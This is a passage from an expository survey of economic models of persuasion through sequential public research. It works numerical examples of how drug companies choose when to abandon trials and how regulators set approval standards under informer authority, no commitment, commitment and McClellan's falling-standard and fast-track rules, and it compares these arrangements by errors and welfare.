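Raising the approval standard from 50% to 60% would reduce the chance of approval from 43% to 34% if the company kept its old rejection standard of 14.6%. But the company also gives up earlier, which reduces the chance to 27%. Out of 100 drugs, the number of bad ones approved falls from about 22 to 11, but the number of good ones abandoned rises from about 8 to 14. If the approval standard is above about 77%, the company does no research on a drug with a 30% prior.

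Henry and Ottaviani call information at the top and at the bottom *strategic substitutes* for the informer. If it has to supply more evidence before approval, it supplies less before giving up. A regulator who looks only at approved drugs would miss this, because the informer never applies for approval of the good drugs that a tougher standard leads it to abandon.

### What happens when research becomes free

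As κ approaches zero, the rejection standard also approaches zero (it is roughly κ/2 when κ is small and v is 1), and the chance of approval rises to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. In this limit, the solution is the same as in the static example, where the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted.

The company's total research cost goes to zero as the company becomes more persistent. The expected length of research grows without limit, because it takes a very long time to become nearly certain that a drug is bad. But this length grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/s, while the cost per unit of learning shrinks in proportion to κ.

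Delay lowers the company's value even when research is free. With a discount rate of 0.1 (measuring time so that μ′ = 1), the company still never gives up and still wins approval for 60% of drugs, but the approvals take time to arrive, so its value is only about 0.555. Henry and Ottaviani therefore need both the research cost and the discount rate to go to zero for the informer's value to equal the static one.

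In this limit, it doesn't matter that the company can only continue or stop. Henry and Ottaviani relate this to Morris and Strack's result for the one-person problem, which is that some stopping rule can produce any spread of final beliefs that averages to the prior. Choosing when to stop is therefore as flexible as choosing an experiment, but less so if time or money is scarce.

Zhou (2023), in *Collective Sampling*, uses the same equivalence to study several players who decide together when to stop gathering evidence. He treats each player as choosing a distribution of final beliefs instead of making choices moment by moment, and finds the outcome with concave envelopes. With two players, each can only make the other's chosen distribution less spread out if either can stop the search alone, and only more spread out if both must agree to stop.

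### Why the informer doesn't need to commit to an experiment

In the static model, the prosecutor promises to carry out the investigation he chose and to report what it finds. The stopping model doesn't need the first promise, because the informer never wants to change its plan, or the second, because the evidence is public.

To see why, take an informer at any belief q between the two standards and ask what it would gain from a slightly higher rejection standard. Differentiating its expected payoff with respect to s gives

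(S − q)/(S − s)² × {κ[L(S) − L(s) − L′(s)(S − s)] − v}.

The current belief q appears only in the factor at the front, which is always positive. The best s makes the expression in braces zero, so the best s doesn't depend on q. The same plan is therefore best throughout, as in Wald's problem, and the company can do what it prefers at each moment.

Henry and Ottaviani note that the informer still benefits from one kind of commitment, because it can apply only once and can't return with more data after a refusal. If it could return, the evaluator might refuse an acceptable application in the hope of seeing more evidence.

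### Brocas and Carrillo's earlier model

Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, had already studied an informer who influences a decision only by choosing when to stop public research. In their working paper, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), news arrives in separate pieces. Each piece points to one of two states and is right with a fixed probability above one half. The belief depends only on how many more pieces point one way than the other. News is free and causes no delay.

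Here too, both sides always know the same facts. The informer gains from what neither side knows, and Brocas and Carrillo call these gains "rents of public ignorance". If the prior that the informer's preferred action is right is 1/2, and the evaluator needs a belief of 2/3 to take it, then in cases where the action is wrong, the evaluator still takes it half the time.

They illustrate the model with the chair of a hiring committee, who can prolong a discussion or call a vote. Because the evaluator has three actions, the informer may benefit from stopping after bad news even though more news is free. Suppose the committee hires a candidate if it is at least 80% sure that the candidate is good, turns the candidate down if it is less than 40% sure, and postpones the decision in between. The chair gets 1 if the committee hires, 0 if it turns the candidate down, and y if it postpones.

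If the belief starts at 60%, the chair keeps the discussion going until it reaches 80% or 40%. At 80% the chair calls a vote. At 40% the chair can settle for a postponement or continue until the belief either reaches 80% or falls close to zero. The chance of reaching 80% from 40% is one half, so the chair settles if the payoff from a postponement, y, is more than 1/2. With y = 0.7, the chair settles at 40%, and the expected payoff at the start is 0.85. With y = 0.3, the chair continues, and the expected payoff at the start is 0.75.

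The chair's gain from controlling the debate depends on the committee's cutoffs. Brocas and Carrillo point out that the chair would gain nothing if the committee's probability of hiring rose in a straight line with the candidate's expected quality. Controlling the debate can't change the committee's average belief, so in that case it couldn't change the average probability of hiring either.

They also let the evaluator buy the truth, which reduces the informer's influence even if the evaluator never buys it. Suppose a safe action is worth 1 to the evaluator, and each of two risky actions is worth 1.5 if it suits the state and nothing otherwise. The prior is 1/2, and the informer only wants the evaluator to take one particular risky action. Without the option to buy, the evaluator takes that action once its belief that the action is right reaches 2/3, and the informer succeeds 75% of the time.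 Now suppose the evaluator can learn the state at a cost of 0.3. At a belief of 2/3 it prefers to buy, because buying is worth 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 and acting at once is worth only 1. The informer has to continue until the belief reaches 4/5, where acting is also worth 1.2. Its success rate falls to 62.5%, and the evaluator's expected payoff rises from 1.125 to about 1.31. If the truth were free, the informer would succeed only half the time, which is how often its preferred action is right.

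Henry and Ottaviani describe their informer-authority game as a continuous-time limit of this model. They add discounting and a cost of research, so their informer gives up on a drug that might still be good, even when the evaluator has only two actions. They also vary who can commit and compare the results with what a planner would choose.

In practice, a company may see its results before anyone else does. Brocas and Carrillo argue that their conclusions still hold in this case if the informer can prove what it found. The evaluator treats missing evidence as bad news, so the informer gains nothing by withholding it. More recent work on static persuasion suggests that private experiments are not always harmless. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the receiver doesn't see how many experiments the sender ran, how it designed them or how they turned out, and the sender chooses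 which results to reveal. Under a certain condition, the sender can still do as well as with full commitment, but only in the equilibrium that favours it most.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits publicly to an experiment but can then run others in private and report only the results it likes. No equilibrium gives the sender its full-commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and if the sender could benefit from selective reporting after its ideal experiment. The ability to run secret trials can therefore hurt a company, because it makes the regulator doubt good results.

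### Laboratory evidence

When the 2007 paper came out, Brocas said in a USC news release that the researchers wanted to know whether people understand their ability to manipulate information, and whether they do it optimally. *Information gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, 2012) tested a related game in the laboratory, with two informers who have opposite interests instead of one informer. Each can pay for public evidence about an unknown state to sway a decision maker. In equilibrium, an informer whose costs rise gathers less evidence, and its opponent gathers more.

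Subjects played 40 matches and mostly behaved as the theory predicts. They bought more evidence when their own cost was low and when their opponent's cost was high. About 15% of their decisions were mistakes relative to the equilibrium. The rates of over-sampling (39%) and under-sampling (8%) add up to far more than 15%, so they must mean that subjects kept buying 39% of the time when they should have stopped, and stopped 8% of the time when they should have bought. The overall figure then implies that subjects should have stopped at a little under a quarter of their decisions.

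In theory, people buy evidence up to a sharp limit and then stop, but the subjects' purchases tapered off around that limit. The subjects also showed little sign of learning over the 40 matches, so more practice of the same kind might not have removed their errors.

Henry and Ottaviani cite the experiment as evidence that informers treat information as a strategic substitute. It supports the general idea that people spend less on evidence when persuasion becomes harder. But it involves a rival who can respond, rather than a regulator with a fixed standard, and it doesn't measure how one informer's rejection standard changes with S. If over-sampling carries over to drug research, companies will give up later than the model predicts. In the running example, an informer who quits at 10% instead of 14.6% would win approval for 50 drugs in 100 instead of 43, and 25 of those 50 would be bad.

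Another experiment raises doubts about constant standards. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2021) studied individuals and groups who paid for information before making a decision, with nobody trying to persuade anyone else. When people gathered evidence step by step, their decisions became less accurate over time. In the two-state model, a decision that takes three years should be as reliable as one that takes three months, because both are made at the same belief. The subjects seem to have accepted weaker evidence the longer they searched. Groups that decided by majority rule were especially hasty and inaccurate.

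Frechette (2017) presented results from a related experiment, a static persuasion game in which senders could commit to how they would report. Senders gave more information to receivers who demanded more, as the theory predicts. But they gave more than predicted when the receiver could verify their reports, and less than predicted when the receiver couldn't.

Brocas, Carrillo and Wilkie (2011), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Impact of Local Market Structure*, had subjects act as media firms that could suppress or garble information. Consumers were better informed with four firms than with two, and better still with six. This fits Brocas and Carrillo's claim that competition weakens an informer's influence. However, these firms distorted information they already had instead of deciding when to stop gathering it.

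## Letting the evaluator ask for more or commit to a standard

Under informer authority, a refusal ends the game and leaves the evaluator with an expected payoff of zero. Under no commitment, the company can resume research after a refusal, so the evaluator can refuse a drug at 60% and wait for better evidence. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to American drug regulation after a 1938 law, which let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ask for more evidence than companies had volunteered.

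The company chooses when to give up based on the approval standard it expects, and the evaluator chooses when to approve based on how long it expects the company to persist. The previous section derived the company's best reply, so only the evaluator's is left to derive.

### How much evidence the evaluator wants

Suppose first that nobody discounts the future. In the running example, approval at a belief of S is worth 8S − 4 to the evaluator, and the chance of getting there is (q − s)/(S − s). The evaluator's expected payoff is therefore

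(8S − 4)(q − s)/(S − s).

If the prior is 30% and the company gives up at 20%, the evaluator's expected payoff is 0 for an approval standard of 50%, 0.2 for 60%, 0.4 for 80% and 0.5 for 100%. The payoff keeps rising with the standard S because its derivative with respect to S has the same sign as 4 − 8s, where s is the belief at which the company gives up. This is positive whenever s is below the 50% cutoff. More evidence sometimes turns an approval into a rejection, but only when the belief has fallen below the cutoff, where the evaluator wants to reject anyway. The evaluator always prefers to wait because the evidence costs it nothing.

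The company knows it would have to pay for research until the belief reached 100%, which would take forever, so it never starts. Without discounting, the evaluator gets no evidence at all because it is free to ask for more.

Discounting gives the evaluator a reason to stop, because patients wait longer for a good drug while research continues. At the myopic cutoff, approval is worth zero, so delaying it loses nothing and the evaluator still wants to continue past the cutoff. As the belief that the drug is good rises, approval becomes more valuable and delaying it loses more.

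Rearranging the condition in Henry and Ottaviani's online appendix gives a simple formula for the best standard. Let φ be the proportional fall in a good drug's discounted chance of approval when the standard rises by one unit of log-odds. Then

S/(1 − S) = (q̂/(1 − q̂)) × (1 + 1/φ).

The evaluator takes the odds at its myopic cutoff and multiplies them by a number greater than one. With R₁ and R₂ as defined earlier, and H again the distance between the two standards in log-odds,

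φ = −R₁ + (R₂ − R₁)/(e^((R₂ − R₁)H) − 1).

With a discount rate of 0.1 and time measured so that μ′ = 1, the evaluator would approve at about 92% if the company never gave up. The best standard falls to 90% if the company gives up at 30%, and to 86% if it gives up at 41%.

The evaluator asks for less evidence when the company is quicker to quit. The point of waiting is to catch bad drugs before they reach the market. Rejection saves the evaluator an expected loss of 3.6 if the company abandons a drug when its chance of working is 5%, but only about 0.7 if the company quits at 41%, because the drug might well have worked. Henry and Ottaviani call information at the top and at the bottom *strategic complements* for the evaluator and substitutes for the informer.

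### Where the two replies cross

In equilibrium, each party's standard is the best reply to the other's. The company's rejection standard rises with the approval standard, and the evaluator's approval standard falls as the rejection standard rises, so the two best-reply curves cross exactly once. Henry and Ottaviani prove (Proposition 2) that this crossing is the only equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current belief. Both standards are higher than under informer authority.

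With the same discount rate of 0.1, the crossing is as follows.

| | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval standard | 92% | 86% |
| Rejection standard | 13% | 41% |
| A drug with a 30% prior | The company starts research | The company never starts |

When research is cheap, this works well for the evaluator. Of 100 drugs that each have a 30% prior chance of being good, it eventually approves about 21, and fewer than two of those are bad. The company abandons about 10 good ones. Under informer authority, the evaluator would approve about 56, half of them bad.

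At κ = 0.5 the company does no research on these drugs, although it would do some under informer authority. The evaluator would be willing to promise approval at, say, 65%, but the company has no reason to trust that promise. Once the belief reached 65%, the evaluator would want to wait for more evidence, and the company would already have paid for the research.

### Committing to a standard

Under evaluator commitment, the evaluator binds itself to an approval standard. The company then picks its best rejection standard, so the evaluator in effect chooses a pair of standards from the company's best-reply curve.

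Henry and Ottaviani show that the evaluator should commit to a more lenient standard than it would choose without commitment. The no-commitment standard is the evaluator's best response to the point at which the company quits. If that point stayed fixed, a small cut in the standard would lower the evaluator's payoff only in proportion to the square of the cut. But the cut also makes the company persist for longer, which raises the evaluator's payoff in proportion to the cut itself. For a small enough cut, the gain is larger than the loss.

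The gain from the company's reaction can be much larger than the direct loss from lowering the standard. With κ = 0.5, a discount rate of 0.1 and a drug with a 50% prior, lowering the standard from 86.4% to 85.2% would reduce the evaluator's expected payoff by about 0.0003 if the company didn't react. But the company responds by giving up at 39.6% instead of 41.4%, and the evaluator's expected payoff rises from 0.52 to 0.60.

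Commitment also makes the problem solvable without discounting, because the evaluator can no longer keep asking for more. In the running example, with a 30% prior and κ = 0.5, its options include these:

| Approval standard | Company gives up at | Chance of approval | Evaluator's gain per approval | Evaluator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.6% | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 19.1% | 27% | 0.80 | 0.213 |
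| 64% | 21.2% | 21% | 1.12 | 0.230 |
| 70% | 24.8% | 11% | 1.60 | 0.183 |
| 75% | 28.4% | 3% | 2.00 | 0.068 |

The best standard is about 64%. Raising it to 70% makes the company give up earlier, and the evaluator's payoff falls to 0.183. If the company still gave up at 21.2%, the payoff would rise to 0.288. With κ = 1, the best standard is about 57%, the company gives up at about 25%, and the evaluator's expected payoff is only 0.08. The evaluator has to be more lenient when research is more expensive, because the company is closer to giving up.

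Commitment widens the range of drugs that companies study, though not to every drug. In the discounted example with κ = 0.5, companies study drugs with priors between about 15% and 86% under commitment, compared with 41% to 86% without it. If the prior is below 14.6%, the company won't do research even for a standard of 50%, and the evaluator would lose by promising anything lower. Whether commitment is good for society also depends on the company's profits and costs.

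### Why the evaluator later wants to change the standard

Unlike the planner's and the informer's standards, the evaluator's best commitment depends on the current belief. For κ = 0.5 without discounting:

| Prior | Best approval standard | Company gives up at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 17% |
| 30% | 64% | 21% |
| 40% | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 28% |

A lenient standard helps the evaluator when the drug does badly, because the company keeps testing, but if the drug reaches the standard, the evaluator has to approve it on weaker evidence than it would like. Leniency is therefore less worthwhile for a promising drug, which is more likely to reach the standard and less likely to do badly.

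This creates a *time inconsistency*, meaning a plan that is best at the start stops being best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the evaluator commits to a standard of 64% for a drug with a 30% prior, and good results raise the belief to 50%. The evaluator's expected payoff is now 0.75. If it could choose again, it would set a standard of 75% and expect 0.93. The lower standard was meant to keep the company from quitting early on, and that risk has mostly passed.

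A regulator that gave in to this temptation would soon lose the benefit of commitment, because companies would expect a higher standard from the start. Rules that are hard to change therefore have some value, even when changing them would improve the decision at hand.

After bad results, the evaluator would like to lower the standard. When the belief falls to 21.2%, the company is about to quit, which would leave the evaluator with nothing. If the evaluator could choose again, it would offer a standard of about 57%, and the company would continue until the belief fell to 17.7%. Both sides would benefit from this change, which suggests that the evaluator should have promised it from the start.

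### A standard that falls after bad news

In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, McClellan (2022) works out the best promise of this kind. The evaluator can commit to any rule, including one that depends on the whole history of results. The company can quit at any time, and neither pays the other.

He begins with a two-step version of the argument. In the running example, the evaluator sets a standard of 64% and promises to lower it to 57% if the belief falls to 21.2%. Nothing changes for drugs that reach 64% first. For the rest, the evaluator gets a second chance to approve at a belief above its own cutoff, which raises its expected payoff from 0.230 to 0.270.

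The same reasoning applies when the belief falls to 17.7%, and to smaller and smaller steps. McClellan proves (Theorem 1) that the best rule depends on only two things, the current belief and the lowest belief so far. It works like this:

1. The evaluator sets an initial standard and keeps it fixed as long as the company is willing to continue.
2. If the belief falls to the point where the company would quit, the evaluator lowers the standard by just enough to keep it going.
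3. If the belief recovers, the standard stays where it is. It falls again only when the belief reaches a new low.
4. At a fixed rejection standard, the evaluator stops making concessions and the project ends.

When the evaluator pays nothing for research, it stops making concessions once the approval standard has fallen to the myopic cutoff, because lowering the standard further would mean approving drugs that the evaluator expects to do more harm than good. If the evaluator pays part of the research cost, it stops sooner.

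For κ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.1, the rule comes out roughly as follows.

| Lowest belief so far | Approval standard |
|---|---|
| 50% or higher | 91% |
| 40% | 85% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 15% | 50%, and the project is about to end |

If belief in a drug starts at 60%, the standard for approval is 91%. If that belief falls to 40% and then recovers, the evaluator approves the drug at 85%. For a drug that starts at 30%, the standard is 76% from the outset, because the company wouldn't begin research if it were higher.

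At each new low, the company is only just willing to continue, even though it knows that further bad news will bring further concessions. This is because the bad news also makes the company more pessimistic about the drug, which offsets the benefit of the lower standard.

The evaluator could keep the company going in other ways, such as cutting the standard sharply for a time and then raising it. According to McClellan, the rule is gradual because the evaluator does best to keep the standard steady for as long as it can. A constant standard is optimal for a single decision maker, and his *Supplement to "Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms"* (2022) shows that it is still optimal if the company's only chance to refuse to take part is at the start. The standard falls because the company can quit halfway.

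The gain over a fixed standard can be large. Without discounting, the evaluator in the running example starts at 77%, the highest standard the company will accept, and lowers it each time the belief that the drug is good falls to a new low. Its expected payoff is about 0.37, compared with 0.23 under the best fixed standard. Of 100 drugs, it approves about 30 instead of 21, and the company abandons 10 good ones instead of 17. The evaluator also approves between 10 and 11 bad drugs instead of about 7. The company's expected profit at the start is zero, because the evaluator never lowers the standard more than it has to.

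Under the falling standard, unlike a fixed one, drugs that take a long time to win approval are also more likely to be bad, because they are more likely to have had setbacks that lowered the standard. This prediction could be checked against data. In the table, 9% of the drugs approved at the initial standard are bad, compared with 39% of those approved after the belief has fallen as low as 20%.

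### Does the falling standard need commitment?

McClellan also shows that this rule, unlike fixed standards, is the same for every prior. When the belief that a drug works first falls to 20%, the standard for approval is 61%, whether the belief started at 30% or 60%.

The evaluator may still regret its promise. If a drug has been down to 20% and recovered to 50%, the evaluator has to approve it at 61%, whereas it would set a standard of 91% for a new drug at 50%. McClellan thinks a regulator like the FDA can resist the temptation to break its promise because it deals with many drugs. If it broke its word on one, companies could punish it by doing less research on the next.

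He finds that even a single drug can be enough if the company can pause research without giving up for good, because each side's expectations about the other then keep the rule in place. Suppose the rule requires approval but the evaluator refuses. The company then pauses and expects approval at any moment. No more evidence is coming, so the evaluator gains nothing by waiting and approves. If the company pauses too early, the evaluator expects it to start again soon and doesn't approve.

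This doesn't contradict Henry and Ottaviani's result that the no-commitment equilibrium is unique. They consider only behaviour that depends on the current belief, while in McClellan's equilibrium both sides' behaviour also depends on the lowest belief so far. The lack of commitment is therefore harmful only if the two sides can't coordinate on the better equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict whether they would.

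### Repeated trials

Real regulators don't announce a continuously falling standard, but McClellan points out that they can get a similar effect by letting companies run another trial after a failed one and applying the same pass mark to it.

In the running example, a first trial that takes a drug from 30% to 64% raises the log-odds by 1.42. If the first trial instead goes badly and the drug falls to 21.2%, a second trial that raises the log-odds by 1.42 takes it to only 53%. The regulator has kept its pass mark for each trial, but it has approved the drug on weaker evidence overall.

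He also cites the FDA's 2018 proposal to lower the approval standard for Alzheimer's drugs after many failed trials had discouraged companies. He acknowledges that this example supports his model less directly, because the failures involved many different drugs and his model has only one. The FDA may also have had medical reasons to change the criteria. But his reasoning still applies if failures of earlier drugs make companies pessimistic about later ones.

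### When the company knows more than the evaluator

So far both sides have started with the same belief. In practice, a company may have learned something from laboratory work or animal studies that the evaluator hasn't seen. McClellan models this with two kinds of company, one confident and one doubtful. The evaluator would like to set a lower standard for the confident company, since its drug is more likely to work. But if the evaluator asked companies which kind they were, the doubtful company would claim to be confident too.

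The evaluator's solution is to offer two tracks and let the company choose. The doubtful company's track is the falling standard described above, although the numbers may differ. The confident company's track can be a *fast track*, which has the following stages:

- The approval standard starts low and stays fixed. There is also a fixed failure point.
- If the results fall to the failure point, the company leaves the fast track. The project continues, but the approval standard jumps up.
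- The standard then comes down gradually as the results reach new lows, until it is at a level the evaluator would choose for a confident company.
- It stays there until the confident company itself would quit, and then falls as before.

The threat of a higher standard deters the doubtful company more than the confident one, because the doubtful company thinks failure is more likely. Suppose the fast track ends when the evidence has moved the log-odds by 1 in either direction. A company that is 80% sure its drug works then expects a 36% chance of failure, while one that is 40% sure expects a 55% chance. The evaluator can therefore attach a penalty to failure that the confident company is less likely to face.

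At the failure point, the evaluator can either reject the drug outright or raise the standard to the level at which a doubtful company posing as a confident one would quit immediately. The doubtful company gets nothing either way, but under the higher standard a company that really is confident carries on and produces more evidence.

McClellan proves this result (Theorem 2) for the case where the confident company is sufficiently sure of its drug and the evaluator pays nothing for research. The confident company doesn't always get the lower initial standard. Doubtful companies quit sooner, so the evaluator may need to be more lenient with them to get any research done. In the supplement, he shows that if the evaluator would approve even the doubtful company's drug when forced to decide immediately, the confident company's initial standard is no higher than the doubtful company's. This condition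 is demanding, since in the running example it would require a belief above 50% for the doubtful company.

Private information also makes commitment more important. To stop the doubtful company from lying, the evaluator may have to promise it approval at a belief below the myopic cutoff. At that belief, the evaluator would rather reject the drug, so the equilibrium with pauses would no longer sustain the rule.

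The FDA has offered fast-track programmes since 1988, and a company can lose its place if the results disappoint. McClellan sees this as a match for the fast track in his model, though the match is only partial. The FDA's programmes are for drugs that treat serious conditions with an unmet need, while his is for companies confident in their drug, whatever it treats. He suggests regulators could extend such programmes beyond serious conditions.

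Higher research costs for the company always hurt the evaluator when both sides share the same information, but they can help when the company has private information, because a doubtful company is less willing to pay for trials it expects to fail. If trials cost the company nothing and it gained equally from good and bad drugs, the evaluator couldn't separate confident companies from doubtful ones. McClellan takes this as an argument for making companies pay for their own trials instead of having the government fund them.

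The evaluator also does better with a company that knows for certain whether its drug works than with one that knows no more than the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator offers both the same falling standard. A company that knows its drug is good never quits, so good drugs do at least as well as they would with an uninformed company. A company that knows its drug is bad quits sooner than an uninformed one would, so fewer bad drugs are approved.

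## Comparing the arrangements by errors and welfare

McClellan's falling standard is the best rule for the evaluator, but a rule that suits the evaluator may be bad for the company or for the two combined. Henry and Ottaviani judge their three arrangements against a planner who adds up both sides' payoffs. They compare first the errors each arrangement produces and then total welfare.

### Fewer bad approvals, more good drugs lost

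The approval standard is lowest under informer authority, higher under evaluator commitment and highest under no commitment. The rejection standards come in the same order, because the company gives up sooner when approval is harder to win. Informer authority therefore produces the most false positives and the fewest false negatives, and no commitment does the opposite.

Henry and Ottaviani measure false positives by the approval standard and false negatives by the rejection standard. Error rates give the same ranking of the three arrangements. Raising either standard lowers the share of bad drugs that win approval and raises the share of good drugs that the company abandons, so raising both strengthens both effects. In the running example with κ = 0.5, moving from informer authority to evaluator commitment cuts the share of bad drugs approved from 31% to 11% and doubles the share of good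 drugs abandoned from 28% to 56%.

Only more research could reduce both errors at once, and the company pays for the research.

### The case of free research

If research is free and nobody discounts the future, the company never gives up on a good drug. No arrangement then produces false negatives, so only the false positives matter.

Under informer authority, the evaluator approves 60 out of 100 drugs, and half of those are bad. The planner gains 5 from each good drug approved and loses 3 from each bad one, for an average net gain of 0.6 per drug studied. An evaluator that can require more evidence waits until it is certain and approves only the 30 good drugs. This raises the average to its maximum of 1.5, so the evaluator should have the power.

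For no commitment, this result is fragile, since without discounting even a tiny research cost stops the company from starting.

### Why research ends too early

Under every arrangement, once research is costly, the company gives up at a higher belief than the planner would (Proposition 4), because it ignores what the evaluator gains from approval. With κ = 0.5 and an approval standard of 64%, approval is worth 2.12 to the two sides together but 1 to the company. A planner who had to use that standard would continue until the belief fell to 12.5%, whereas the company stops at 21.2%.

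Informer authority removes this conflict. At a belief of 50%, the evaluator gains nothing from approval on average, so the whole social gain goes to the company. The company quits when the belief falls to 14.6%, as would a planner who had to approve at 50%. A planner who could choose both standards would approve at 75%, where approval is worth more, and would therefore continue until the belief fell to 12.1%.

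"Too early" here refers to the belief at which research stops, and stopping too early doesn't always lose more good drugs. Out of 100 drugs, the company abandons 8.3 good ones under informer authority, and the planner abandons 8.7. The company quits after less bad news, but it also wins approval sooner, so a good drug has less time to produce a series of unlucky results.

### How there can be too few false positives

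Informer authority does not always let through too many bad drugs. The planner's approval standard falls as research gets more expensive, and in the running example it is down to 49% at κ = 2, while the standard under informer authority stays at 50%.

The two standards are equal when κ is about 1.84. Above that, even informer authority requires more evidence than the planner would, and the other arrangements require still more. Henry and Ottaviani describe false positives in this range as socially insufficient. Nobody benefits from the approval of a bad drug in itself, but the additional research and the loss of good drugs involved in preventing it outweigh the harm avoided.

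When research is cheaper than this, the standard the evaluator commits to can be too low or too high, because it is higher for more promising drugs. With κ = 0.5 and a prior of 30%, the evaluator requires 64%, below the planner's 75%. The two standards are equal at a prior of about 50%, and the evaluator's is too high for drugs with a higher prior.

### Adding up the payoffs

Both sides do at least as well under evaluator commitment as under no commitment (Proposition 5). The evaluator could always commit to the standard it would have used anyway, so the power to commit can't hurt it. If it chooses a different standard, that standard is lower, which the company prefers. In the running example with κ = 0.5, both sides get nothing under no commitment. Under evaluator commitment, the evaluator gets 0.230 and the company gets 0.058.

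Informer authority and evaluator commitment are harder to compare because the company prefers the first and the evaluator prefers the second. The results below are for a prior of 30%, with payoffs and costs given per drug.

| | Informer authority, κ = 0.5 | Evaluator commitment, κ = 0.5 | Informer authority, κ = 1 | Evaluator commitment, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, per 100 drugs | 43.4 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 15.1 |
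| Bad drugs approved | 21.7 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 6.6 |
| Good drugs abandoned | 8.3 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 21.4 |
| Research cost | 0.183 | 0.147 | 0.188 | 0.122 |
| Company's payoff | 0.251 | 0.058 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| Evaluator's payoff | 0 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Total welfare | 0.251 | 0.288 | 0.119 | 0.109 |

Commitment yields higher welfare than informer authority at κ = 0.5 but lower welfare at κ = 1. At κ = 0.5, switching 100 drugs from informer authority to commitment prevents about 14.3 bad approvals, which raises welfare by 43, and about 8.6 good ones, which lowers it by 43. These effects cancel out, so commitment's advantage comes from reducing research costs by 3.6.

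At κ = 1, the switch prevents only 8.8 bad approvals, which raises welfare by about 26, and loses 6.8 good ones, which lowers it by 34. Research costs fall by more than before, by 6.6, but not enough to make up the difference. The evaluator's best standard is now only about 57%, which screens out fewer bad drugs for each good drug lost.

The ranking changes at a κ of about 0.77. Informer authority does better there because the company persists for longer. False positives have not become too rare at that point, since the planner would still prefer a higher approval standard than either arrangement provides.

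Henry and Ottaviani prove that such a switching point exists in general. When the planner's approval standard equals the evaluator's myopic cutoff, informer authority gives the planner's solution, since the company also picks the planner's rejection standard. Commitment to a higher standard must give lower welfare in that case. Small changes in cost change welfare only slightly, so informer authority must also give higher welfare than commitment at somewhat lower costs.

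Total welfare per drug over a wider range of costs shows how much is at stake:

| | κ near 0 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.50 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.145 | 0.014 |
| Informer authority | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.013 |
| Evaluator commitment | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.109 | 0.010 |

In this example, informer authority is never ahead of commitment by much more than 0.01, while commitment is ahead by about 0.4 at κ = 0.1 and by 0.9 when research is nearly free. Someone who didn't know the cost of research would therefore risk a much larger loss by choosing informer authority than by choosing commitment.

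### Whose gains count

All of the welfare under informer authority is company profit, so a planner who cared only about patients would never prefer it to commitment. At κ = 1, the ranking reverses if the planner weights the company's net payoff less than about 0.89 times as heavily as the evaluator's. At κ = 2, the threshold is about 0.64.

Equal weights make sense if the profit is a real gain to society. If a new drug mostly takes sales from a rival's similar drug, much of the profit is the rival's loss, and counting all of it makes informer authority look too good. Some researchers leave profit out altogether. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) defines social utility as the benefit to society from an approved product minus the regulator's spending on subsidies.

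### If bad drugs cost the company money

So far, the company has earned the same from a bad drug as from a good one. If it instead has to pay patients 0.5 whenever an approved drug turns out to be bad, the planner's solution doesn't change, because the payment only moves money between the two sides. But approval is now worth less to the company, and patients, who bear less of the harm, are willing to approve at 46.7%. At κ = 1, total welfare is about 0.095 under informer authority and 0.098 under commitment, so even this modest liability reverses their ranking.

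Liability can be useful when firms do too much research. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) shows that this can happen in a model where a product can be withdrawn after launch and the firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one unless it is liable for harm. Even when the regulator sets the approval and withdrawal standards at their socially best levels, the firm researches too much if a good product benefits nobody else, because it profits from approval while others bear the risk. The firm researches too little if a good product benefits others a great deal.

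Biased companies therefore do not always abandon research early. In the 2019 model they do so because the evaluator can refuse any drug that would harm it on average, so every approval leaves the evaluator at least as well off.

### Patience

Discounting favors informer authority, because a higher approval standard delays good drugs as well as bad ones. Henry and Ottaviani show that with enough discounting, informer authority is the better arrangement even when research is free. In the running example, this requires a discount rate of about 1.24 times the speed of learning, μ′. At the earlier speed of 0.5 per year, that is 62% a year, which is far too high to be realistic. If learning were ten times slower, about 6% a year would be enough.

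The comparisons also assume that the company and the evaluator are equally patient, but a company under pressure from investors may be less patient than the public. When research is free, the company never quits, however impatient it is. When research is costly, an impatient company quits sooner, and the effect is larger under a tougher approval standard. With κ = 0.5 and a company discount rate of half of μ′, the company's rejection standard rises from 14.6% to about 16% if approval requires 50%, and from about 20% to 22% if approval requires 62%. The chance of approval falls by about 4% in the first case and 13% in the second, so a company's impatience weakens the case for commitment.

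Under informer authority, the evaluator gains nothing from the research, so it has no reason to wait for it. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) notes that in Henry and Ottaviani's model, if the evaluator could decide at any time and waiting were costly, it would act at once and persuasion would fail completely. In the running example, it would reject at 30%, and total welfare would be zero. Informer authority therefore needs a rule that prevents the evaluator from deciding before the company applies.

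### Better forms of commitment

The comparison so far has assumed that the evaluator commits to a fixed standard. McClellan showed that the evaluator can do better by lowering the standard after bad news. Henry and Ottaviani reply that this doesn't affect their main welfare result, because even a falling standard never goes below the evaluator's myopic cutoff. So if research is so expensive that the planner would approve below that cutoff, informer authority is still closer to what the planner wants.

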